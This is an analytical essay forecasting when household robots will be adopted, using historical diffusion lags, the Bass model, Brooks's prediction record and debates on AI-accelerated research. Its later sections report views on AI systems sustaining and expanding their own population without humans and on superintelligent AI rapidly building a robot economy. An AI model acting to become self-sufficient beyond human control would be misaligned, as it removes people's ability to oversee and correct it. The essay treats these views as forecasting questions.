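Marketing researchers use a measure closer to household ownership. They look for the take-off, when sales of a new product jump, usually after years of staying low. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the period of low sales for each of 30 products in the United States. If each take-off came the year after this period ended, as it did for personal computers, the median time from first sale to take-off was 10 years. The middle half of the products took between 6 and 22 years. Compact disc players took 2 years, and electric blankets took 37.

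A take-off in sales is easier to see in hindsight. Bayus and colleagues write that companies sold only a few thousand personal computers a year between 1974 and 1981, then more than 3 million in 1982, a 291% increase. But that increase implies sales of about 770,000 in 1981, so "a few thousand" can describe only the earliest years. Someone watching the market in 1981 might reasonably have thought take-off had already happened.

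The time before the first sale varies too. People had the idea of a personal computer in the 1950s and the technology for it in the 1960s, but nobody sold one until 1974. The trash compactor went on sale a year after its inventors patented it in 1970. A forecaster who starts from the invention therefore has to add another uncertain lag.

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied only household durables. They defined take-off as the first year sales growth crossed a threshold that depended on the existing level of sales, because a small market can double without much changing. For 16 products launched after the Second World War, take-off came an average of six years after launch. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its original level, and 1.7% of potential buyers had the product.

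In the United States, 1.7% of households is about 2.2 million homes. For NEO, the price would be

$20,000 × 0.63 = $12,600.

Sales of many products in Golder and Tellis's sample took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, and $1,000 in 1950 would be more than $13,000 now, but most of the products were still far cheaper than a humanoid robot.

Researchers disagree about what causes take-off. Golder and Tellis found that falling prices were strongly associated with it. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, attribute it more to new companies entering the market, improving the product and making it better known. A surge of new companies usually comes before the surge in sales. The later study by Bayus and colleagues suggests that rapid price cuts may even delay take-off by making the market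 less attractive to new companies.

Humanoids already have many makers and falling prices, so both theories could be used to argue for an early take-off. But a forecaster could not safely subtract years based on either theory while the causes remain disputed.

### Have the lags become shorter?

All of these studies suggest that newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented, with about the same trend before and after 1950. Golder and Tellis found that products launched before the Second World War took an average of 18 years to take off, compared with six for those launched afterwards. Among the 30 products listed by Bayus and colleagues, the median lag was 19 years for those dating from 1945 or earlier and eight years for later ones.

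The trend can't continue in a straight line. The average lag for the personal computer, invented in 1973, was 14 years. Subtracting 4.3 years per decade gives a lag of minus 7 for something invented in 2022, so countries would have adopted it in 2015. Fink and colleagues use a percentage decline instead, which avoids negative numbers. For rich countries, their equation gives a typical lag of

e^(3.673 − 0.00678 × 202) ≈ 10 years

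for a technology invented in 2022, which is 202 years after their base year of 1820. But the year of invention explains only about 20% of the variation among rich countries, so the true lag could easily be much shorter or longer.

Part of the apparent acceleration arises because the data end in 2023. A technology invented in 2009 can't show a 40-year lag by then, so the data omit slow technologies from recent decades but include slow ones from the nineteenth century.

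The newest technologies in the working paper are also unusual. The only ones from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies introduced before 1950 to 15 years for those introduced after 2000. But their table gives 7 and 2 years for the two networks introduced after 2000, so the figure of 15 must describe some other group.

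Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles spread much more slowly than the internet did. Like them, robots have to be built in factories and cost a lot to replace, so the average lag for digital technology is probably too short for robots, and the postwar household products are a better guide.

### Products that never took off

These lags come from successful technologies and leave out failures, which creates survivorship bias. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, all 30 innovations that Agarwal and Bayus studied led to successful new markets.

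It can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose that 40% of new household machines eventually take off, and that half of those do so within eight years. A forecaster who studies only the successes will give a new machine a 50% chance of taking off within eight years. The true chance is

0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

The 40% is invented for the example, and the real share is hard to find because failed products leave few records. A table of take-off times would omit both Jibo and Hyperloop, for example. Jibo, a talking robot for the home, went on sale in 2017, and its maker closed about a year later. Hyperloop, an example Brooks gives, was a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, and every company working on it has now shut down.

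Because many firms are trying different designs, a forecaster can give household robots in general a higher chance of eventual success than a single company's product, such as NEO. But a forecast based on these lags should still include some chance that the robots are never widely adopted, or are adopted only after several failed attempts.

### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing four processes. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within months. Well-engineered software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

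The lag studies are of little use for estimating how long the research stage takes, because they start with an invention that worked. The personal computer roughly fits Brooks's range of 10 to 20 years, with about two decades between the idea and the first sale. But his main example, the neural networks behind today's language models, took about 60 years. Brooks allows for such cases, but they make his range a weak guide to when a hard problem will be solved.

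He gives no length of time for hype, so nobody can test that part. His example is AI agents, which he says went from nothing in mid-2025 to advertisements on San Francisco's buses within about a year. The warning is still useful for robots, because press coverage of them can grow much faster than the number of chores they can do.

Brooks's deployment figure need not conflict with the six years that Golder and Tellis found, because their period ends when fewer than one potential buyer in fifty has the product. The slow spread of personal computers and robot vacuums through American homes supports his figure.

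Smartphones are a partial exception. About half of American adults had one by 2013, six years after the first iPhone, although other smartphones had been on sale since the 1990s. ChatGPT is a clearer exception, since people can use it by opening a web page. Brooks is thinking of companies that must reorganise their work around new software, which takes longer. Twenty years from a good product to mass ownership seems reasonable for an expensive machine that has to fit into a household.

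His figure of 50 years for economic change is close to Comin and Hobijn's average of 47 only by coincidence. Their lag ends when a country starts using a technology, while his 50 years begin only after people are using it on a large scale.

### What the Bass equation needs

Marketing researchers often forecast sales with an equation that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people buy a new product on their own initiative, while others buy it because people around them have it. In its simplest yearly form,

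new buyers = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N).

M is the number of people who will eventually buy the product, and N is the number who already have, so M − N people have yet to buy. The coefficient p is the share of those remaining people who buy each year without being influenced by earlier buyers. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows as N approaches M. Typical values for past products are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

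Before the first sale, a forecaster has no data to estimate p, q or M. The equation also counts time from the launch, so it can't predict the launch date. Even a few years of sales data don't help much. The table compares a market of 1 million buyers, where p is 0.03, with a market of 10 million, where p is 0.003. In both, q is 0.38.

| Year after launch | Sales, 1 million eventual buyers | Sales, 10 million eventual buyers |
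|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 40,200 | 41,300 |
| 3 | 52,700 | 56,700 |
| Peak | 110,000 in year 8 | 961,000 in year 15 |

After three years the two markets differ by less than 8%, a gap that ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Yet one will eventually have ten times as many buyers as the other, and its sales will peak seven years later.

*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasters need sales data long enough to show the peak. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, points out that forecasters who have seen the peak no longer need the model. A forecaster can borrow p and q from an earlier product, but must again choose an analogue and still guess M.

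### How accurate these forecasts have been

Analogies can improve a forecast if people use them carefully. In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong published a test in which experts predicted the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict. Forecasts derived from their lists were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

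This supports using several analogues instead of one. But the experts were choosing among a few possible decisions, and such forecasts are much easier to score than forecasts of when a new machine will arrive. Nobody has direct experience of a general-purpose household robot becoming popular, either.

Analogies have a less encouraging record for new products. Vartanova and colleagues cite work by Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, among others, on two recurring problems. Forecasters have no clear rule for choosing an analogue and lack data on products that failed.

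Golder and Tellis did better with a statistical model that used price, market penetration and year of introduction. Its expected average error in predicting the year of take-off was 1.9 years at a product's launch and 1.2 years when predicting one year ahead. These are good results, but they apply to products that had already gone on sale and did take off. The model can't predict when a company will first sell a robot worth buying.

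Brooks's 2018 forecasts for driverless taxis were part of a longer list, running to 2050, which he has scored publicly every year since. Most of the forecasts give an earliest date, and some give a latest date. He based the dates on how much already existed. If nobody had demonstrated something in a laboratory, he considered it a long way off. He expected quick progress only when a similar technology was already in wide use.

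He knew that his rules could fail. They would have led him to expect the internet to switch to IPv6, a newer addressing system, by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6's share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", according to the columnist Michael Hiltzik. In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven more before their dates had passed, which left 19 open. Two of the seven predicted that before 2028 no robot would carry packages from a van into a house, and none would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He declared both correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability.

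His predictions that something would happen by a given date are a harder test, because they can fail by being too optimistic. He expected suborbital tourist flights to happen more than once a week by 2026, but they did not. One of the two operators last flew in June 2024, and the other paused its flights in January 2026 to work on a Moon landing. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now considers that prediction in grave danger of failing.

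Another weakness is that Brooks judges his own predictions. He has added a category for events that seem to have happened but differ from what people had promised. This keeps companies from claiming success by changing a definition, but it could also help a forecaster avoid admitting a mistake. His record is good evidence that useful products arrive much later than impressive demonstrations, but weaker evidence for any particular date he gives.

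### Which past cases count?

Forecasters often say they are taking the "outside view" when they compare a new case with past ones instead of reasoning about its details. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued that people should stop using the term. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but by then people also used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, or doubting a claim because it sounded strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that these other methods work.

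His criticism applies to debates about robots. Someone who dismisses a household robot by 2030 because it sounds like science fiction has not measured a base rate, and neither has someone who extrapolates the recent growth in humanoid shipments. Either may be right, but each needs a separate argument. As a defender of the term could point out, all these methods protect people from trusting a detailed story too much, but that doesn't make them equally reliable.

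Even with more precise wording, a forecaster must still choose which class of earlier products to compare robots with. The table applies four classes, all drawn from the 30 products that Bayus and colleagues list, to a robot that first goes on sale in 2026.

| Reference class | Products | Median years to take-off | Take-off for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 30 | 10 | 2036 |
| Products first sold after 1945 | 15 | 8 | 2034 |
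| Electronics first sold from 1960 onwards | 7 | 8 | 2034 |
| Machines for cleaning and laundry | 4 | 19 | 2045 |

Cleaning and laundry machines do the work most similar to a robot's, but their long lag may have had more to do with the period than with the chores. Companies first sold all four machines between 1911 and 1935, and their median lag of 19 years is the same as the median for all the products in the list from before 1946. Many homes had no electricity in those years, and the Depression and the war made expensive purchases difficult.

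The postwar class is therefore the most reasonable of the four, though some of its 15 products, such as antibiotics and turbojet engines, are unlike robots. The middle half of these products implies take-off between 2030 and 2036. All of these dates assume that NEO, the robot on sale in 2026, is not one of the failures and is useful enough to count. There is not yet evidence that it is that useful.

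How quickly a product takes off also depends on the country. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, a study of 16 products in 31 countries, found that products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, followed by the other Nordic countries, the United States and parts of Europe. A forecast based on the world average would probably be too late for these countries and too early for most poor ones.

### Predicting ownership without sales

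To avoid choosing an analogue, Vartanova and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether people's opinions of a product could predict how many households own it. In a 2022 survey, 678 American adults reported which of 65 products someone in their household owned and rated the products they knew on a seven-point scale. The researchers later had the AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rate the same products.

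Their main model predicted ownership of a product from the number of years since its launch and four ratings: how useful it is, how easy it is to use, how enjoyable it is, and whether people who matter to the user think they should use it. To test the model, the researchers fitted it to 64 of the 65 products and predicted ownership of the one left out, repeating this for every product.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in percentage points |
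|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
| Years since launch and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years since launch and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years since launch and Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The AI ratings roughly halved the error, but the models may have had an unfair advantage because, by 2026, they had been trained on years of text about which products had succeeded. Vartanova and colleagues tested for this by comparing older and newer versions of the models on 16 recent products. The newer versions did not consistently rate successes higher or failures lower. The researchers could not run the same check on the original 65 products, because even the older versions had been trained on text about how those had fared.

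The models' rating of other people's opinions is especially doubtful because it seems to measure how widely people use the product instead of what they think of it, and usage is close to the outcome being forecast.

The method also failed to improve predictions of change. Assuming that ownership would stay the same between 2022 and 2025 gave an average error of 3.2 points. A model using only 2022 ownership and the product's age reduced the error to 2.56 points, and adding the ratings left it at about 2.6. The test was not very sensitive because ownership changed little in those three years, but a forecast of when robots will spread depends on predicting this kind of change.

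Vartanova and colleagues then applied the model to 11 new products. It predicts 2027 ownership of 1.04% for NEO using Opus 4.7's ratings and 0.44% using GPT-5.5's. The corresponding figures for the R1, a small humanoid from Unitree, are 0.36% and 0.17%.

These percentages look cautious, but they are almost certainly too high. If they applied to all of the roughly 130 million American households, NEO would be in

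130 million × 0.0044 ≈ 570,000 homes

on the lower prediction, and about 1.35 million on the higher one. Denain and Rivière expect all humanoid makers together to reach an output of only about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The model has no information about how many robots 1X can build, and its main version leaves out whether people consider a product good value for its price.

The researchers say that their results describe people like those they surveyed, who may differ from Americans in general. They also suggest that a later study could check the predictions. That will be difficult for NEO, because in a survey of 683 people, the size of their 2025 follow-up, one prediction would mean about seven owners and the other about three.

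## Where historical lags stop applying to robots run by AI

Adding a historical lag to a starting year for robots assumes that robots will develop much as the earlier product did. But a robot controlled by a learned model might gain new abilities after it is sold and help build other robots, neither of which a compact disc player could do. The table compares the five cases with household robots on the points that matter most.

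| Case | Working machine when the lag starts | Could it improve after sale? | Jobs one system could do | Who did the research | Did the product help make more of itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Benz's car, 1886 | Hardly | One | People | A little, as trucks supplied factories |
| Personal computer | Hobby kits, 1975 | Yes, with new programs | Many, each with its own program | People | A little, through design software |
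| Self-driving car | None until about 2019 | Yes, with updates | One | People | No |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3, 2020 | Yes, with new models | Many, with one model | People | Hardly, at first |
| Wartime factories | Tanks and planes already in service | Hardly | One per product | People | A little, through machine tools |
| Household robots | None shown yet | Yes | Several, with one model | People, with growing help from AI | Not yet |

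Personal computers and ChatGPT gained abilities after people had started using them, so their histories give some indication of how such gains affect adoption. But AI did little of the research in any of the five cases, and none of the products built its own successors. The five lags therefore provide no evidence of how much sooner robots would arrive if AI did much of the research or robots built their own successors.

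### When the lag starts

A lag measured from a working machine can't predict when the first working machine will appear. As of mid-2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He writes that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. Physical Intelligence did test its robots in real homes, but those robots did particular chores and had wheels, so they could not have climbed stairs.

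The first working robot will also be harder to date than the first working car, because a learned robot's success rate rises gradually. On the curve that fits Xiaomi's tests, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% would take

(30 ÷ 10)^(1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 39 times as much data.

If the largest collections doubled every year, that would take a little over five years. Two forecasters using the same lag could still differ by five years if one counts a robot as working at 70% and the other waits for 90%.

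### Robots that improve after people buy them

A company can send a new AI model to every robot it has sold, so a family might own a robot for some time before it becomes useful. A forecaster who starts counting years of adoption only when a capable robot exists would then start too late, because some homes would already have the hardware.

Those robots could also help produce the better model. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects a "self-improvement flywheel" for general-purpose robots, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Robots at work produce data, developers train a better model on it, and the better model makes more robots worth buying.

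Tesla has already tried selling hardware before the software was ready. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In January 2025 Elon Musk conceded that the company would have to replace the computer in older cars whose owners had paid for the self-driving software. Robots sold this way may also need new parts, because a software update can't add a touch sensor or strengthen a wrist.

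A robot must also last until the update arrives. Suppose a capable model appears at the start of 2030, robots last three years, and humanoid shipments double every year from IDC's count for 2025. Companies would have shipped about 72,000 in 2027, 144,000 in 2028 and 288,000 in 2029, so roughly 500,000 would still be working. In early 2026, under 3% of humanoids went to the category of uses that includes housework. At that share, the update would reach at most about 15,000 homes. Households may well buy a larger share by then, and a robot that works two hours a day may last longer than three years. But even ten times as many robots would reach only about one in a thousand American homes.

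Brooks would expect delays even without the hardware problem, since he thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread. His example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and that, by his account, Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But Microsoft had to decide to change how it worked, and a robot's owner has to do much less to get an automatic update. His figure therefore fits how long people take to buy a robot better than how long new abilities take to reach robots already in homes.

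### One model for many chores

Developing one household machine used to help little with the next. Engineers who had perfected the washing machine still had to develop the dishwasher, so each product had its own lag. A learned model can carry over some of what it has learned. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with industrial arms despite having no data on folding with those arms, and researchers used GPT-6 Astra on eight robots without training it on any of them. If models become able to carry over much more, many chores could become possible within a year or two of one another, and lags measured one product at a time would be a poor guide to when that will happen.

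In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how far AI's abilities will extend. Cotra works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra points out that models became able to code, hold conversations, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. She expects the harder physical tasks to follow a similar pattern.

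Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper, more durable and easier to repair. If a simple machine can do 90% of a job, a factory can pay a person to carry parts to it.

Home robot sales so far fit Lee's view, since people buy many robot vacuums and lawn mowers but hardly any robots with arms. But a family has no room for a separate machine for each of 50 small chores, and loading a dishwasher, making a bed and picking up toys all require a machine that can reach and grip. The main evidence against Cotra's pattern is that robots still gain abilities unevenly. The same model scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of simulated attempts and packed two lunches in 6%.

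Having many robot companies also protects less against delays when they rely on similar models. When dozens of firms were designing early cars, one could fail while another succeeded. If most robot makers depend on the same kind of model and it stops improving, they will all be late.

### How much AI speeds up research

Unitree has a loop in which an AI model writes control code for a robot, tests it and scores the result, work that engineers have traditionally done themselves. The time this saves depends on how easy the code is to test and score. A simulator can run many trials at once and automatically detect whether a robot fell over, so an AI model could try many versions of a walking program overnight. Judging whether a shirt is neatly folded is harder, and a trial on a real robot takes as long as the chore itself, plus the time someone needs to crumple the shirt again for the next trial.

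Some of the most detailed measurements of AI-assisted research come from Anthropic's mostly software-based work on its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an index of how much of that work AI does. Claude "led" 26% of it in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

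Claude models rated about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's July records to produce the index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Even if the ratings are right, they measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

The results on speed are much less dramatic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. It describes the model as far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers. METR (2026) separately examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at the company, partly by giving the model five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic says the outside testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

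METR also conducted a longer inquiry inside Anthropic between August and October. According to a second-hand summary by Globaia, the company's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. The part due to AI would then be

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old pace,

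which is compatible with Anthropic's failure to find a doubling. The uncertainty is large, since METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3.

AI can do a lot of the work without speeding up the whole very much, because the remaining steps take as long as before. At Anthropic, people's review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

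overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

Suppose a robot company spends 40% of its development time on code and analysis and 60% on trials with real robots. If AI makes the code and analysis ten times faster, development overall is only 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times as fast. Even if code and analysis took no time, it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Robot research probably gains less from AI than Anthropic's research does, unless simulators can replace most of the physical trials.

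Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as working about 40 times as fast, but argues that five times as fast would be enough. It puts the equivalent figure in another group's model at around eight. If Redwood Research is right, a fairly modest further improvement in AI could noticeably shorten the research stage.

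Cotra's argument depends on what AI will do later, so the present figures don't refute it. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she sets out three milestones for AI research:

- Adequacy, when AI could make at least some progress with no people involved.
- Parity, when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people.
- Supremacy, when removing the people would speed research up.

She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She thinks the resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from orders of magnitude less data. If they can, the Xiaomi curve would be far too pessimistic.

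This is the best reason to distrust a lag from a period when people did all the research, but the dates are Cotra's guesses. She also writes that it will be hard to tell when AI first becomes adequate for research, because nobody would hand the work over to a system that could barely manage it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

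Faster research would also shorten only part of the wait. If robots need ten more years of research at the old pace, working 1.8 times as fast would cut that to about five and a half. Companies would still take just as long to build factories and find customers.

### Robots that build robots

Carmakers had to hire more people or buy more machinery to raise output, because cars could not build more cars. Robots that could do any factory job might remove that limit by building more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its authors call rough, estimates how fast production could then grow.

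In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and receive instructions as they work. Forethought estimates a gain of about tenfold, rounded down from the product of three factors: 2 from better workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from people moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more of themselves. A possible third stage relies on microscopic machines and has little relevance to housework.

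Forethought estimates the initial growth of the robot population in two ways. One compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. For American manufacturers in 2022, the ratio was about 48%, so at that rate they would need roughly two years to produce as much capital as they had. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The calculation assumes that industry can redirect its capacity, since most factories make food, medicines and other things that are no use for building factories.

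The other method asks how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot can work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, while costing $100,000:

$100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 3 × 2) ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

Forethought again estimates a doubling time for robots of about a year or less, after allowing for the cost of building factories quickly and the savings from cheap AI labour. Elsewhere in the note it suggests a few years, and it says the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six.

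The five-month figure depends heavily on how well the robot works. Rivière and Denain found that household robots were typically two to ten times slower than people. A robot that worked around the clock at half a person's speed would take 20 months to pay for itself. At a tenth of a person's speed, it would take more than eight years and would probably wear out first.

Wear matters even for fast robots. If robots could build enough new ones to double their number in a year, the population would grow at a continuous rate of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 a year before losses. If each robot lasted three years on average, about a third would wear out each year, leaving

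0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36 a year, or a doubling time of about 1.9 years.

With an average life of one year, losses would exceed production and the population would shrink.

Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, because companies get better at making a product as they make more of it. From past rates of cost reduction, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the figure is three and the first doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, then three months, and so on. The total time is

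3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years,

by which point the formula gives an infinite number of robots. Growth obviously has to slow before then, and Forethought suggests a fastest doubling time of days or weeks. If the first doublings take two years each and growth accelerates only after every fifth one, the same sum is 20 years, so a forecaster can get almost any speed by varying two poorly known numbers.

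Others expect even faster growth. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes his view that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. Building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, so this would require new ways of building factories or converting existing ones quickly.

None of this can make robots pass Wang's test sooner, because the loop starts only when robots can do nearly all the work of making robots. A machine that fails one errand in five is far from that level. But if robots do reach it, the lags seen with the car or the computer would greatly overstate the time between a capable household robot and mass production.

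### What still takes as long as before

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Cotra discusses the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of a self-driving car have to wait for it to encounter failures it can learn from, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. Both problems apply to household robots. A simulator can supply some failures in advance, but only those its programmers thought of or had data about, which may not include a toddler putting a toy in the robot's gripper.

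Software updates make safety approval harder. A test of one car design applies to every identical copy, while a robot may behave differently each time its AI model is replaced. In the earlier safety example, a company needed 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury. If it replaced its model every month, it would never have a long record for the one in use, and it would need 360,000 robots to collect that much evidence on each version. It could instead update less often, or argue that most of the old evidence still applies. Waymo's safety record, for example, covers many versions of its software.

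Liability for injuries also becomes more complicated. An accident might involve the robot's maker, a separate company that trained the model, a remote operator and an owner who left a pan on the stove. The European Union's revised product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can hold a manufacturer responsible for defects in its updates. This gives companies a good reason to release new abilities slowly. Insurers will also need claims data before they can price the risk with much confidence.

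Repair depends on parts that wear out. One of UBTECH's new humanoids has 53 independent joint movements. If the mechanism behind each lasts ten years on average and they fail independently, something breaks about every

10 years ÷ 53 ≈ 10 weeks.

For a robot to break down only once a year, each mechanism would have to last an average of 53 years. A robot could keep working with a stiff finger, and better software might reduce wear by making it move more gently. Engineers can also test parts faster than owners use them. Two hours of use a day for ten years is 7,300 hours, which a nonstop test covers in about ten months. AI can help analyse the failures, but engineers still have to wait for the parts to wear out.

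Household budgets won't adjust as fast as AI research moves either. NEO's rent of $499 a month is about $12.50 an hour if the robot saves its owner 40 hours a month, and about $50 an hour if it saves only ten. A better model could lower that hourly cost immediately, and would probably attract many families who already pay a cleaner. But most families don't pay anyone for housework, so for them even a much more capable robot would be a new expense of almost $6,000 a year.

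### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own population if every human died. This is far more demanding than Wang's test and would require machines to run the mines, power plants and chip factories as well as build the robots. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) called this plausible within five to ten years, and in the debate she considers it more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

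Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views of robot hardware. Cotra leans towards thinking that inadequate AI is the main reason humanoids aren't useful yet, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, a better model could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee doubts that current hardware comes close to matching the precise movements and many touch sensors of a human hand, or the durability of a body that can work for decades.

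Two tests in which people controlled robots offer some evidence for Lee's view, though the remote controls may have contributed to the results. NEO's predecessor took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water with a human making all the decisions, so better AI alone would not have made it quick. Experienced operators folded shirts with industrial arms only about as successfully as π0.7 did. The model's poor results on simulated chores such as packing lunches favour Cotra, because simulated robots don't wear out.

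They also disagree about how far a production trend can be extrapolated. Cotra asked whether it would be sensible to extend the trend once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going, but thinks repairability does not improve as predictably. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having, however cheaply the company can build it. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

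Lee's main example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he saw them working well and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a combination of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits. Brooks counts at least three people for every food robot delivery: one to load the robot, one to unload it and one to take over remotely.

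The example is weaker evidence against Cotra's view than it seems, because Starship's robots do one low-paid job and she expects general robots to do many valuable ones. The journalist Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, made a similar point about chip factories, where the incentive to automate is much stronger. The incentive to automate housework is closer to Starship's. Housework has great value to the people who do it, but few of them would pay as much to avoid it as a factory would pay to automate.

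Cotra and Lee would change their minds in response to similar evidence. Cotra wants figures for the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids built each year, and would move her dates later if general-purpose robot models stopped improving. Lee would move his earlier if humanoids became cheap and reliable in large numbers, even with poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. But Cotra would count specialised robots as progress towards automation, while Lee would see a boom in fixed factory arms with few humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role.

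## Published dates and a worked estimate

Published dates for capable robots range from 2027 to 2060. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, from one robot that can do most chores to billions of robots in homes.

### Who predicted what

Wang He of Galbot expects the industry's breakthrough around 2028, when robots should manage 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training, according to The Next Web. He gave his reasoning in an interview covered by 王 (2026), in *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上，2028年将迎行业“ChatGPT时刻*. He said robot models are now roughly where language models were with GPT-2 and will be somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 2028. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released ChatGPT three years and nine months later. Adding that lag to August 2026 gives May 2030, so Wang He is assuming robots will improve almost twice as fast as language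 models did.

He gave no date for robots in homes. He said they must first become extremely safe, because ordinary owners may not know how to stop one in an emergency.

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence is more optimistic about homes. In September 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast reported that his median date for robots running households entirely on their own was 2030. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called humanoids "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Journalists at the time took him to mean wide use in factories. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

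Rodney Brooks disagrees with all of them. He wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He expects that in 15 years the successful robots will have wheels and several arms, and that people will still call them humanoids.

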